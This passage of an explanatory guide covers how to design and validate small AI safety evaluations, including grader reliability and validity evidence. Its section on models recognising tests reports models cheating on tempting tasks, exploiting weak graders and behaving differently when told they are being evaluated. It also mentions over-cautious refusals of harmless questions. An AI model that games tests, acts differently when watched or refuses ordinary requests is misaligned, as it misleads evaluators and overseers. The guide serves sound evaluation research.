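Educators find such test takers by testing the same students before and after teaching. Cox and Vargas introduced an index based on this in 1966. The language-testing newsletter Shiken calls it the difference index and defines it as the share of students who get an item right after the course minus the share who got it right before. For a rubric from 0 to 4, the equivalent is the change in the mean score divided by 4. Educators can also compare experts with novices. Gordon (1976), in *A Comparison of Three Bases for Determining Item Discrimination*, set out to test whether that comparison, the difference index and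 the usual D would select the same items.

For safety prompts, the natural pair to compare is one model before and after its safety training. Developers have both versions. Outside evaluators can use open-weight models whose makers released both, or can train a copy to misbehave. This approach suits a small evaluation because the evaluator knows in advance which version should do better, and so does not need the total score. The other 29 prompts can therefore measure different traits.

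In this invented example, an evaluator runs six prompts 20 times on each version of a model. The evaluator also runs them on the safety-trained version with an instruction to refuse everything. Each figure in the middle columns is a mean rubric score.

| Prompt (invented) | Eight models | Before safety training | After safety training | Told to refuse everything | Before-and-after index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
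| Recipe for a nerve agent | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| Help with "something evil" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Storing a pesticide and making it deadlier | 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| The same request, with a rubric that rewards any refusal | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| Which cleaning products are unsafe to mix | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 | −0.30 |
| A poisoning method disguised as fiction | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.05 |

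The nerve-agent prompt does not discriminate among the eight models, but it has the highest index in the table. The model gave the recipe before its training, so the evaluator has good reason to keep the prompt. Even the untrained version got full marks on the request for "something evil", so that prompt could probably be dropped.

The two pesticide rows show that the index can miss a faulty rubric. Safety training makes models refuse more, so a rubric that rewards any refusal has a slightly higher index than the sound rubric, which also calls for advice on safe storage. The difference is clear for the version told to refuse everything, which scores 2.0 under the sound rubric and 4.0 under the faulty one.

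The question about cleaning products is sound, but it has a negative discrimination index because training had the side effect of making the model too cautious.

The last row shows why prompts should not be selected by this index. The model fails the disguised request both before and after training, so the prompt's index is close to zero even though it reveals a remaining danger. Choosing the prompts with the largest gains would fill the test with problems the developer has already solved. Van der Linden made a related criticism of before-and-after indices in education, saying they lead to a "meaningless maximization of posttest scores". He also objected that they depend on the particular group of students and give only a global picture of an item's discriminating power.

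The index depends on which groups are compared, which seriously limits what the hypothetical evaluator can conclude. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1, 20 runs per version give the index a margin of error of about ±0.15, but that margin applies only to this pair of versions. The evaluator has only one pair from which to judge whether the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones in general, and another company's training might give a different result.

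The two versions may also differ in ways other than safety. A model not trained for conversation may ramble in reply to a dangerous request and earn a 4 because it said nothing useful. A fairer comparison uses an earlier version that already follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse. If the safety training included requests very similar to the prompt, a large gain may show only that the model learned to handle this wording.

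A model trained to misbehave provides a clearer contrast, but the evaluator learns only that the prompt detects that kind of misbehaviour. In the closest real experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 direct requests from HarmBench. When the instruction applied to every request, the models' trait estimates rose by a median of 1.69. For a prompt with a slope of 1 that a model had passed half the time, this increase would raise the pass rate to 84%, giving an index of 0.34. With a slope of 0.5, the index would be 0.20.

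Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the comparison to detect altered models, not to rate prompts. They caution that models acting on an instruction may be easier to detect than models trained to behave differently. An evaluator can add such a comparison in an afternoon, but it only shows how an instruction changes a model's answers to each prompt, and an unsafe model may answer differently.

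## Experiments with human and model graders

Language models can grade some kinds of open-ended answers about as accurately as non-experts, for less than a thousandth of the cost. But some grading models do hardly better than chance on borderline answers, which can decide the score in a safety evaluation.

### Rubric formats compared with expert grades

Evaluators often first try to make automated grades more accurate by reworking the rubric. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They used four datasets that people had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 answers to harmful requests from HarmBench, 48 answers to biology questions, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Five language models graded each dataset with the original rubric in a single prompt.

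The models then graded the same answers with rubrics altered in three ways. The first was to split the rubric into parts. For essays and HarmBench, another model turned it into weighted subcriteria, while for the biology and DNA tasks the grader checked one required point at a time. The second was to have a model rewrite the rubric with more detailed rules. The third was to have a program tune the instructions on artificial examples. The table gives the errors of one grader, GPT-4.1. Each error is the average distance from the human score as a fraction of the scale, so 0.10 means 0.4 points on a rubric from 0 to 4.

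| Answers | Original rubric | Split up | Rewritten by a model | Tuned by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology questions | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The original rubric did best or nearly best in every row. However, some of the large errors look more like malfunctions than poor judgement. With the rewritten HarmBench rubric, four of the five grading models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437, compared with errors between 0.098 and 0.146 with the original. Different graders rarely go wrong by the same amount, so the new rubric probably led all four to give nearly every answer the same score. Tuning produced a similar pattern on the DNA task, where four models had an error of 0.188. These results show that automatic rewriting can break a rubric,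 and that a few dozen human-scored answers are enough to reveal it. They are weaker evidence against detailed rubrics written by experts.

The results for split rubrics seem to conflict with studies in education, where graders are more consistent when they score each criterion separately. On HarmBench, splitting raised the error of all five models. But a model had written those subcriteria, and a program had set their weights using 85 artificial answers. On the biology questions, where experts had written the list of required points, checking one point at a time reduced the error of the three smaller models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Checking points separately slightly raised the error of the two larger models, and on the DNA task it raised every model's error. An evaluator should probably keep the experts' wording and try splitting it only if the grading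 model is small.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with a few graders who had no special expertise. Three administrative assistants each scored 47 essays, and the model's error was about three percentage points lower than theirs. Three research assistants graded the biology questions, and there the difference could have been due to chance. The study did not make this comparison for HarmBench. All five grading models are now old.

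### Borderline answers to harmful requests

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for grading models, using HarmBench requests and concentrating on answers that are hard to grade. The researchers put 100 of the requests to four open-weight models, both directly and with techniques meant to get past refusals. An automated grader screened the answers, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. The labels ran from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of those 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches these percentages to the wrong groups.)

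Four other grading models, all designed to detect harmful content, then labelled the answers. On a balanced set of 2,746 answers, where guessing would be right half the time, their average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. One grader was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of the time on another's. Moving the threshold between harmless and harmful would not have helped much. On the measure that Hardy and colleagues used for faulty questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one grader scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's answers.

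The screening explains much of the gap between these results and RAND's. It removed the plain refusals, which almost any grader gets right. When failures are rare, a grader can have high overall accuracy and still greatly overestimate the failure rate. Suppose that a tenth of all answers pass such a screen and 22% of those are harmful, while the other nine-tenths are all harmless. A grader that is right 54% of the time on the screened answers and 99% of the time on the rest would be right on nearly 95% of all answers, yet it would report that 5.7% are harmful when the true figure is 2.2%.

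The two studies also differ in other ways. Schwinn and colleagues tested specialised safety classifiers, so their results don't show how a large general-purpose model with a good rubric would have done. Some of the errors may also come from different definitions of harm. The human graders labelled an answer harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, and a grading model may have learned a different standard.

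Agreement between the graders was a poor guide to accuracy. On several requests they were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. When three of the four graders mislabelled an answer, the fourth tended to mislabel it too, and one grader was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three got wrong. Adding a second or third grading model would have left many of these mistakes uncorrected.

Schwinn and colleagues found that keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to grade raised average accuracy to 70%. They chose those requests by how accurately they were graded in the same data, so some of the gain is probably luck. The shorter test also measures something different, because it leaves out kinds of harm that graders struggle to recognise.

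### Agreement after discussion and filtering

Human graders can also raise their agreement by leaving out the hard cases. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied a task with no answer key, judging proposals for AI safety research, to build a set of trusted human preferences for testing models. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

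Baig and colleagues checked whether researchers in one pair preferred the same proposals as researchers in the other pair. This was a sensible design because people who have just discussed a question tend to agree whether or not they are right. Before discussion, the two pairs agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. After discussion, they agreed on 49%.

Agreement rose only when Baig and colleagues limited the analysis to judgements that researchers had made with strong confidence. Among these, agreement was 59% before discussion (76 comparisons) and 68% after (65 comparisons). Discussion may have helped, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement to 83% but left only 19 of the original 353 comparisons.

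To get enough usable pairs, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals on different topics. The benchmark has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals. They estimated agreement at 77% by picking each proposal's score at random from those given by the researchers in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 benchmark pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

Both figures measure agreement only on pairs where one researcher was confident and saw a large difference, so they don't show how often experienced researchers agree about proposals in general. The recorded discussions show what else the filters may have removed. In 32% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or not known about earlier work, and discussion can correct such problems. But in 44% of cases, the researchers expected different results from a technique or disagreed about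 what makes research valuable. These differences are part of research judgement, and a benchmark that leaves them out mainly tests whether a model can recognise the clear cases.

The same thing can happen with a safety rubric. If two graders disagree about whether a partial refusal deserves 2 or 3, their discussion may reveal a vague line in the rubric that the evaluator can rewrite. If the evaluator drops the prompt, agreement rises, but the test loses a case where safe behaviour is hard to define. Graders should record their scores before any discussion, and the evaluator should report agreement from those scores.

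Models also failed to follow part of the benchmark's rubric. Graders were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but models gave this weight anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to withhold information that a grading model should ignore, such as which company's model wrote an answer.

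### Changing the grader's model, instructions or run

A cheaper check than collecting trusted labels is to change a detail of the grading that shouldn't affect the scores, then measure how much they move. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, did this with an evaluation about the size of the invented one. Four models answered 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and three answers were excluded, leaving 141. Three language models each graded every answer as safe or unsafe, eight times with each of five wordings of the grading instructions.

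The choice of grading model was the largest source of error in the overall safety rate.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Grading model | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers within a category of harm | 20.8% |
| Answer by grading model | 16.7% |
| Wording by grading model | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions | under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve the grading model add up to 73%. When Messing left out each grading model in turn, their combined share stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single unusual grader caused the result. The graders rated 94% of the answers safe and disagreed mostly about the others, often about whether a refusal was good enough. These are borderline cases like those Schwinn and colleagues studied.

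Adding more answers cannot remove this kind of error. With N answers and M grading models, the main terms in the variance of the average score are:

σ²_answer/N + σ²_grader/M + σ²_answer×grader/(N × M)

An ordinary standard error counts only the variation between answers, so it shrinks towards zero as N grows, while the middle term, the error from the choice of grader, stays the same. In Messing's safety data and a second application, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In another experiment, grading models chose between pairs of chatbot replies. The usual 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 they contained the target value only 78% of the time.

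For the safety data, three grading models with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single grading. Using all five wordings and all eight runs would reduce the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

The largest entry in the table reflects graders' harshness, which cannot change a ranking when the same graders score every model but matters a great deal for a claim such as "94% of answers were safe". Messing's analysis did not include a grader's tendency to favour a particular model's answers, which is the effect that matters most for a ranking.

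The small share of variance due to prompt wording also depends on which wordings the evaluator allows. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no grading model, the questions were the largest source of variance and wording accounted for 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that did not tell the model to answer with a letter and so led to many cut-off responses. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%.

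Kishore's tutorial on generalizability theory uses simulated scores with variances Kishore chose, so its figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real graders. Real differences between the 120 written requests accounted for 67.5% of the variance in single scores. The largest source of error was that the three grading models ranked the requests differently (9.5%), followed by variation between runs (6.7%). These percentages aren't comparable with Messing's because they divide up the variance of single scores.

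The tutorial is still useful for comparing ways to allocate a grading budget. The generalizability coefficient was 0.78 for five runs of the same model and wording, 0.84 for one model with four wordings, and 0.87 for a single score from each of three models. Repeating the full design of three models and four wordings five times raised the coefficient only from 0.93 to 0.94.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects from small changes of wording. Seven language models scored summaries, conversations, chatbot replies and images under four versions of each instruction: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The researchers fitted an item response model with each version of the instruction as an item. They then checked whether each score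 covered an equally wide band of quality under every version, and how precisely the scores measured the quality of each answer.

Choi and colleagues did not split the variance among its sources, so their results don't show which source was largest. The precision of the scores seems to have depended more on the quality being judged than on the choice of grading model. Reliability for all seven models was between 0.34 and 0.53 when they judged whether a conversational reply was understandable, and at least 0.80 when they judged images, although the image scores were the most sensitive to changes of wording. No model met the researchers' standards on every criterion.

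On the conversations, more detailed definitions generally made the scores less sensitive to wording. Asking the model to reason first often helped further, but it made the small model GPT-4o mini less consistent. A longer scale also helped: reliability on three criteria was between 0.57 and 0.87 with three points and between 0.90 and 0.95 with five. Seven points brought no consistent further gain. This mildly supports a rubric from 0 to 4, which has five points. The size of the gain may be misleading, because the item response model counts four almost identical gradings by one model as four separate pieces of evidence.

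### Internal consistency without a second grader

Some reliability coefficients are appealing because they need neither trusted labels nor a second grader. Zhu, whose science checklists were an earlier example of misleading internal consistency, tested three such coefficients on answers with known marks.

Zhu assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each question with its own checklist of ten points. Every answer contained a random selection of the ten. Where a point was missing, Zhu usually filled the gap with a sentence on the same subject that did not make the point, so the grader could not reward answers just for covering a topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each point as present or absent. It failed to return ten usable marks for 30 of the answers, which left 180 answers to 13 questions. Of its 1,800 marks, 85 (4.7%) were wrong.

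KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks. Many testers would call 0.52 poor, but perfect grading would have raised it by only 0.001 on these answers.

Internal consistency depends on the answers because KR-20 rises when some of them contain many more points than others. In Zhu's simulations, the share of points that each answer contains comes from a range of width s, centred on one half, and the grader gets each mark wrong with probability e. For ten points, the variances work out to approximately:

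KR-20 = 100v / (2.5 + 90v), where v = (s × (1 − 2e))² / 12

If every answer has the same chance of containing each point, s is 0 and so is KR-20, even with perfect grading. If that chance ranges from 10% to 90% across answers, s is 0.8 and perfect grading gives a KR-20 of 0.73. With the error rate fixed at 4.7%, the formula gives KR-20 values from 0 to 0.68 as s rises from 0 to 0.8, which matches Zhu's simulated range of 0.01 to 0.68.

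The formula depends on the spread of the answers, s, and the grader's error rate, e, only through the product s × (1 − 2e). A grader that is wrong 10% of the time on answers with a spread of 0.6 therefore gets the same KR-20 as one that is wrong 20% of the time on answers with a spread of 0.8. The product is 0.48 in both cases, which gives a KR-20 of about 0.45.

The pattern of a grader's errors also affects KR-20. If Claude's mistakes had occurred independently at the same rates, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. But 46 of its 85 mistakes were on three questions, and this clustering raised the coefficient to 0.52. When a grader is too generous to an answer as a whole, its marks on that answer tend to agree with one another, so the checklist looks more consistent.

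The other two coefficients concern pass/fail decisions. The table gives their values for a pass mark of five points, along with the share of decisions that were correct.

| Statistic | From the model's marks | From the correct marks |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Share of pass/fail decisions that were right | 0.93 | 1.00 |

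The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, so it is low when many answers score close to that mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer's result matches the one it would get on a much larger set of similar points. Both are useful for judging a checklist, but the perfect grader did slightly worse than the model on both. The 0.93 also leaves out the 30 unusable gradings, and counting them as wrong decisions lowers it to 0.80.

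Zhu recommends reporting any such coefficient alongside its value for the correct marks and the spread of the scores. The same caution applies to the minimum reliability of 0.7 set by Choi and colleagues. They attribute lower values to basic limitations of the grading model, but the value also falls when the answers hardly differ. That could explain the low figures for understandability, if most of the replies were easy to understand.

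### Errors on single checklist lines

The error rates in Zhu's study are more useful than the coefficients. A false accept gives a mark for a point the answer does not make, and a false reject withholds a mark the answer has earned. The model's false-accept rate was 10.4% (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%), and its false-reject rate was 0.1%. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with explaining that the liquid passes through an expansion valve. The answer mentioned that expansion cools the refrigerant but never mentioned a valve.

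As a result, the average answer scored 0.46 points too high out of ten. Weak answers gained most, because they had more missing points for the grader to credit by mistake. On a safety rubric, the same error rates would shrink the gap between strong and weak models by about a tenth. If one model's answers should earn three of four points on average and another's should earn one, the grader's scores would differ by 1.8 points instead of 2.

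The error rate for each checklist line shows which lines to fix first. The 85 errors were on 34 of the 130 lines, and rewriting the five worst, which accounted for 25 errors, could cut the total by up to 29%. The first lines of the checklists had an error rate of 14.4%, about three times the average, and their errors came from nine of the 13 questions. This may be because they came first, or because they made more general points that were easier to read into an answer. Shuffling the lines and grading again would help distinguish these explanations.

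A real evaluation would probably have more errors than this, because eight models would each word the same point differently. Zhu used the same sentence for a point in every answer that contained it, so the grader's task was close to recognizing a repeated sentence.

### Grader checks for 240 answers

An evaluation with 240 answers is small enough for a person to grade in full. The non-experts in RAND's study took about five hours to score 47 essays and four hours to score 48 biology answers. At those rates, 240 answers would take 20 to 26 hours. The table lists four checks for the invented evaluation, assuming each prompt has a four-line rubric.

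| Check | Extra work | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An expert grades every answer without seeing the model's grades | 20 to 26 hours | false accepts, false rejects and overall leniency |
| A second person grades two answers per prompt before any discussion | 5 to 6.5 hours | rubric lines that people interpret differently |
| Two grading models each use two wordings of the instructions | 720 more gradings by a model | scores that depend on the choice of grader |
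| The grading model marks answers edited to lose one point | up to 120 edited answers | lines that earn undeserved credit |

The expert's grades come first because the other checks cannot detect an error that every grading model makes. Grading four lines for each of 240 answers gives 960 marks. If 288 marks should be zero and the grader wrongly gives credit on 10% of those, the evaluator can estimate that rate to within about five percentage points, assuming that errors cluster by prompt about as much as they did in Zhu's study. For one model's 30 answers, the margin is at least ten points, so the check would detect only strong favouritism. A single line has eight marks, which is enough to decide whether to reread it but too few to estimate its error rate.

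To test those single lines, the evaluator can take an answer that deserves full marks, remove the part that earns one point, and check whether the grading model still awards that point. On Zhu's five worst lines, the model averaged five errors per line, and only about six answers per line would have lacked the point. A single edited answer would expose a line that bad roughly four times out of five. For lines that penalise dangerous details, the evaluator can use real failing answers from the weaker models to avoid writing new instructions for causing harm.

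Evaluators can also edit answers to test graders for bias. In a 2025 study cited by Schwinn and colleagues, adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted grading models' preferences by up to 98%. An evaluator could add a one-sentence apology to 30 answers, change nothing else, and compare the scores before and after.

Two grading models are too few to estimate how much grading models vary in general, but they still give four versions of every model's average, and the evaluator can publish the range. If the share of answers graded harmful is 4% in one version and 9% in another, the evaluator should report both figures. If the order of the eight models also changes between versions, the grading is too unstable to support a ranking.

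Once the expert has graded all 240 answers, those grades should replace the model grader's. The model grader's measured error rates matter more if the team wants to grade a ninth model automatically. But the graders that Schwinn and colleagues tested were more accurate on some models' answers than on others', so error rates from the first eight models may not hold for the ninth. The expert could grade the ninth model's 30 answers in about three hours.

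## Expert review and outside evidence of validity

An expert who regrades all 240 answers can show that the scores follow the rubric, but developers usually want to claim more. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. Whether the score supports the claim is a question of validity, and most of the evidence on that question comes from outside the response matrix.

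### Five kinds of evidence

The American testing standards sort evidence of validity into five kinds. Item discrimination belongs to only one of them, internal structure.

| Evidence | What it would show about the invented evaluation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The 30 prompts cover the dangerous requests that the claim is about | none |
| Response process | Models score well because they see the danger and withhold the help | a few, studied closely |
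| Internal structure | The prompts correlate as they should if they measure the intended traits | dozens |
| Relations with other measures | Scores agree with other safety tests and with behaviour after release, and less with tests of general ability | dozens, for correlations |
| Consequences | Using the score leads to safer models without more refusals of harmless requests | those that developers release |

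Testers once treated several of these kinds of evidence as separate types of validity, which let a test maker pick whichever was easiest to show. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in a 1989 handbook chapter that all the evidence bears on a single judgement about how people interpret and use a score. He also said a test can fail in two ways, by leaving out part of the construct or by producing scores that vary for reasons unrelated to it.

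Messick's inclusion of consequences in validity is still disputed. Popham objected in 1997 that the effects of using a test matter but are a separate question from what its scores mean. In 2004 Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a much narrower definition, under which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. Evaluators can find some bad prompts without settling this dispute. For example, a rubric that gives full marks for any refusal fails on either view, because a model's readiness to refuse drives its scores whether or not the request was dangerous.

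### From a score to "safe to release"

Messick's single judgement gives a test maker little idea of where to start. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, developed a more practical approach from the early 1990s. The test maker writes down every inference between the test performance and the final decision, then looks for evidence on each, especially the doubtful ones. Kane usually distinguished four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Suppose the evaluator wants to conclude from model A's average of 3.4 in the invented example that "this model is safe to release".

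Scoring turns the 30 written answers into the score of 3.4. The rubrics must reward the right things, and the graders must apply them correctly. An expert can test both by grading the same answers.

Generalisation extends the average of 3.4 to all prompts of the same kind. With the standard deviation of 0.25 assumed earlier, the average across all such prompts probably lies between 2.9 and 3.9. But if the writers never described the range of requests they were sampling from, nobody can say which prompts count as the same kind.

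Extrapolation uses responses to test prompts to infer what the model does for real users, who may rephrase a request after a refusal or spread it over several messages. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology. Finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed, although the two abilities may overlap. Replies can also depend on whether people use the model through the API or the app, as they did for the suicide-related prompts.

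Deciding whether to release a model requires a standard as well as a score. An average of 3.4 can come from 12 fours and 18 threes, or from 25 fours, one two and four zeros. In the second case, the model gave the dangerous help in full on four prompts. The number of users also matters. A model that passed all 30 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 9.5%, and at that rate 10,000 such requests a day would lead to 950 failures.

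In Kane's approach, strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for weak evidence for another. The evaluator in the example could defend the scoring and give a range for the generalisation, but has no evidence for the last two steps. The results would support a narrower claim, that model A usually withholds dangerous help when someone asks for it in a single message like those in the evaluation.

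Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how much a fuller argument involves. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Only one of the four subclaims supporting this relies on the alignment assessment of the models in question. The others draw on earlier models and on how training works. Another of the eight claims is that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

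### What benchmark makers report

Few AI benchmarks come with this kind of chain of reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 22% of the benchmarks did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed one. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested term. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

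Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a version of kappa, so other reviewers might have produced somewhat different percentages. The review covered only conference papers up to 2024, which leaves out most of the evaluations that companies and governments run themselves. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. There is no strong reason to think private safety evaluations are better defined, but the review isn't enough to tell.

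Some of Bean and colleagues' recommendations suit a small evaluation well. They say a small, well-designed set of items can have higher construct validity than a large one. They advise developers to measure the components of a definition separately, sample items from a described range of tasks, and say what the definition excludes, particularly when the term is contested. For example, a safety team could write at the top of its rubric that refusing everything does not count as safe.

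The working definition in Anthropic's guide suggests two possible gaps in the invented evaluation. Under that definition, a safety evaluation should consider whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. The rubric from 0 to 4 records how much dangerous help a model gave but ignores severity, so full help with a nerve agent and full help with getting into a locked flat both score 0. The thirty prompts are about hurting other people, so they would miss requests the guide also includes from people who mean no harm but could be harmed themselves, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug.

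### Consistent scores for the wrong trait

A safety test can pass every check in the response matrix and still mainly measure something other than safety. In this invented example, the rubrics give most of their marks for well-organised advice on lawful alternatives, which more capable models write better. Safety accounts for 20% of the variance in the trait behind the scores and general capability for 80%, and the two are unrelated. If the trait and the noise on each item both have a variance of 1, every prompt has an item-rest correlation of 0.70 and the 30-prompt average has a reliability of 0.97. Even if two graders agreed on every mark, the average would correlate with safety at only 0.44.

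Greater capability can also lower scores. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but may do worse on a test of potential for harm. If a weak model tries to explain how to make a poison but gets the chemistry wrong, its answer provides no dangerous help. That answer could deserve a 0 or a 4, depending on whether the rubric judges the attempt or the result, and the rubric's writers need to decide which before grading begins.

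The usual statistical check is to compare the test with other tests. Its scores should correlate with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and less with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes both patterns and traces them to a 1955 article by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. The results can be awkward. On large safety benchmarks, models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones.

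This comparison is hardly possible with eight models. If the invented evaluation correlated at 0.80 with another safety test and at 0.50 with a reasoning test, the 95% intervals would be 0.22 to 0.96 and −0.32 to 0.89, respectively.

An evaluator can learn more by testing the suspected skill directly, as Bean and colleagues recommend for skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. For the prompt about storing a pesticide and making it deadlier, the evaluator could ask each model only about safe storage. A model that still gives poor storage advice is losing marks for lack of knowledge, and the remedy is to give expertise fewer marks in the rubric. This comparison works with a single model.

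Omitted harms are harder to notice because statistics can be calculated only for prompts that are in the evaluation. If the evaluation contains nothing about self-harm, a model that encourages it can still get the highest score, and the omission won't make any of the 30 prompts look worse.

### Models that recognise the test

Extrapolation also fails if a model recognises a test and behaves more or less safely because of it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, notes that a model may concentrate on passing the test, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because nobody seems likely to get hurt.

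Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents behave in evaluations and in real use, on long tasks where an agent has to decide what to do about a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations, though people usually fear the opposite. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did, and a correct objective moved success rates in the opposite direction from a wrong one. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrong.

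*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the more familiar pattern in a small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 showed little change, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, picked because the line seemed likely to matter, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result does not necessarily conflict with that of Hsu and Arnesen.

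The same post shows how a model's ability to recognize a trap could mislead someone comparing models. Across a benchmark of such tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice judged that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, much of the threefold difference reflects which model recognizes the traps.

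Such a benchmark would look good on item statistics. Suppose eight models are equally unsafe with real users, but the four newest recognise the test and score one point higher on every prompt. If the noise on each prompt has a variance of 1, each prompt has an item-rest correlation of about 0.42 and the overall average has a reliability of 0.88.

Developers have begun to publish figures on how often models recognise tests, but these are hard to use. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of transcripts from automated behavioural audits scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript, and a judge then scores it. A score of 6 or more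 means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

Taken literally, this definition implies that awareness affected some choice in more than two-fifths of the audits. It leaves out whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, and by how much. This is the main complaint in the post by cheema, who also finds the system card's wording confusing. The figure comes from audits, so it may not apply to short prompts like the 30 in the invented evaluation. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

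An evaluator can measure part of the effect with Hsu and Arnesen's method. Each model answers the 30 prompts as written, then three more times with an added line that says this is a test, gives the true objective, or gives a false one. For eight models, that means 720 extra answers. If the change in score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change for one model has a margin of error of about 0.36 points, so a large effect would be visible within a single model. A result of no change is harder to interpret, because the model may behave the same way everywhere, or it may have detected the test from the start, so that the extra line added no information.

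### Checking prompts by reading them

Reviewers can look for gaps in content before any model has answered. Before seeing the prompts, they should list the harms the claim is meant to cover, because people who read the prompts first tend to think of the same harms as the writers did. The evaluator then counts how many prompts address each listed harm.

The experts can then rate how relevant each prompt is to the written definition of the construct. A common method, popular in nursing research, is to rate each prompt from 1 to 4 and calculate the share of experts who give it a 3 or 4. In this invented example, five experts rate four draft prompts for a test of whether models withhold dangerous help.

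| Draft prompt (invented) | Experts giving 3 or 4 | Index | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a pesticide and making it deadlier | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | keep |
| Getting into a locked flat | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | ask the fifth expert why |
| Reproducing the lyrics of a new song | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | move to a separate copyright test |
| Tips on using adult dating apps | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | remove |

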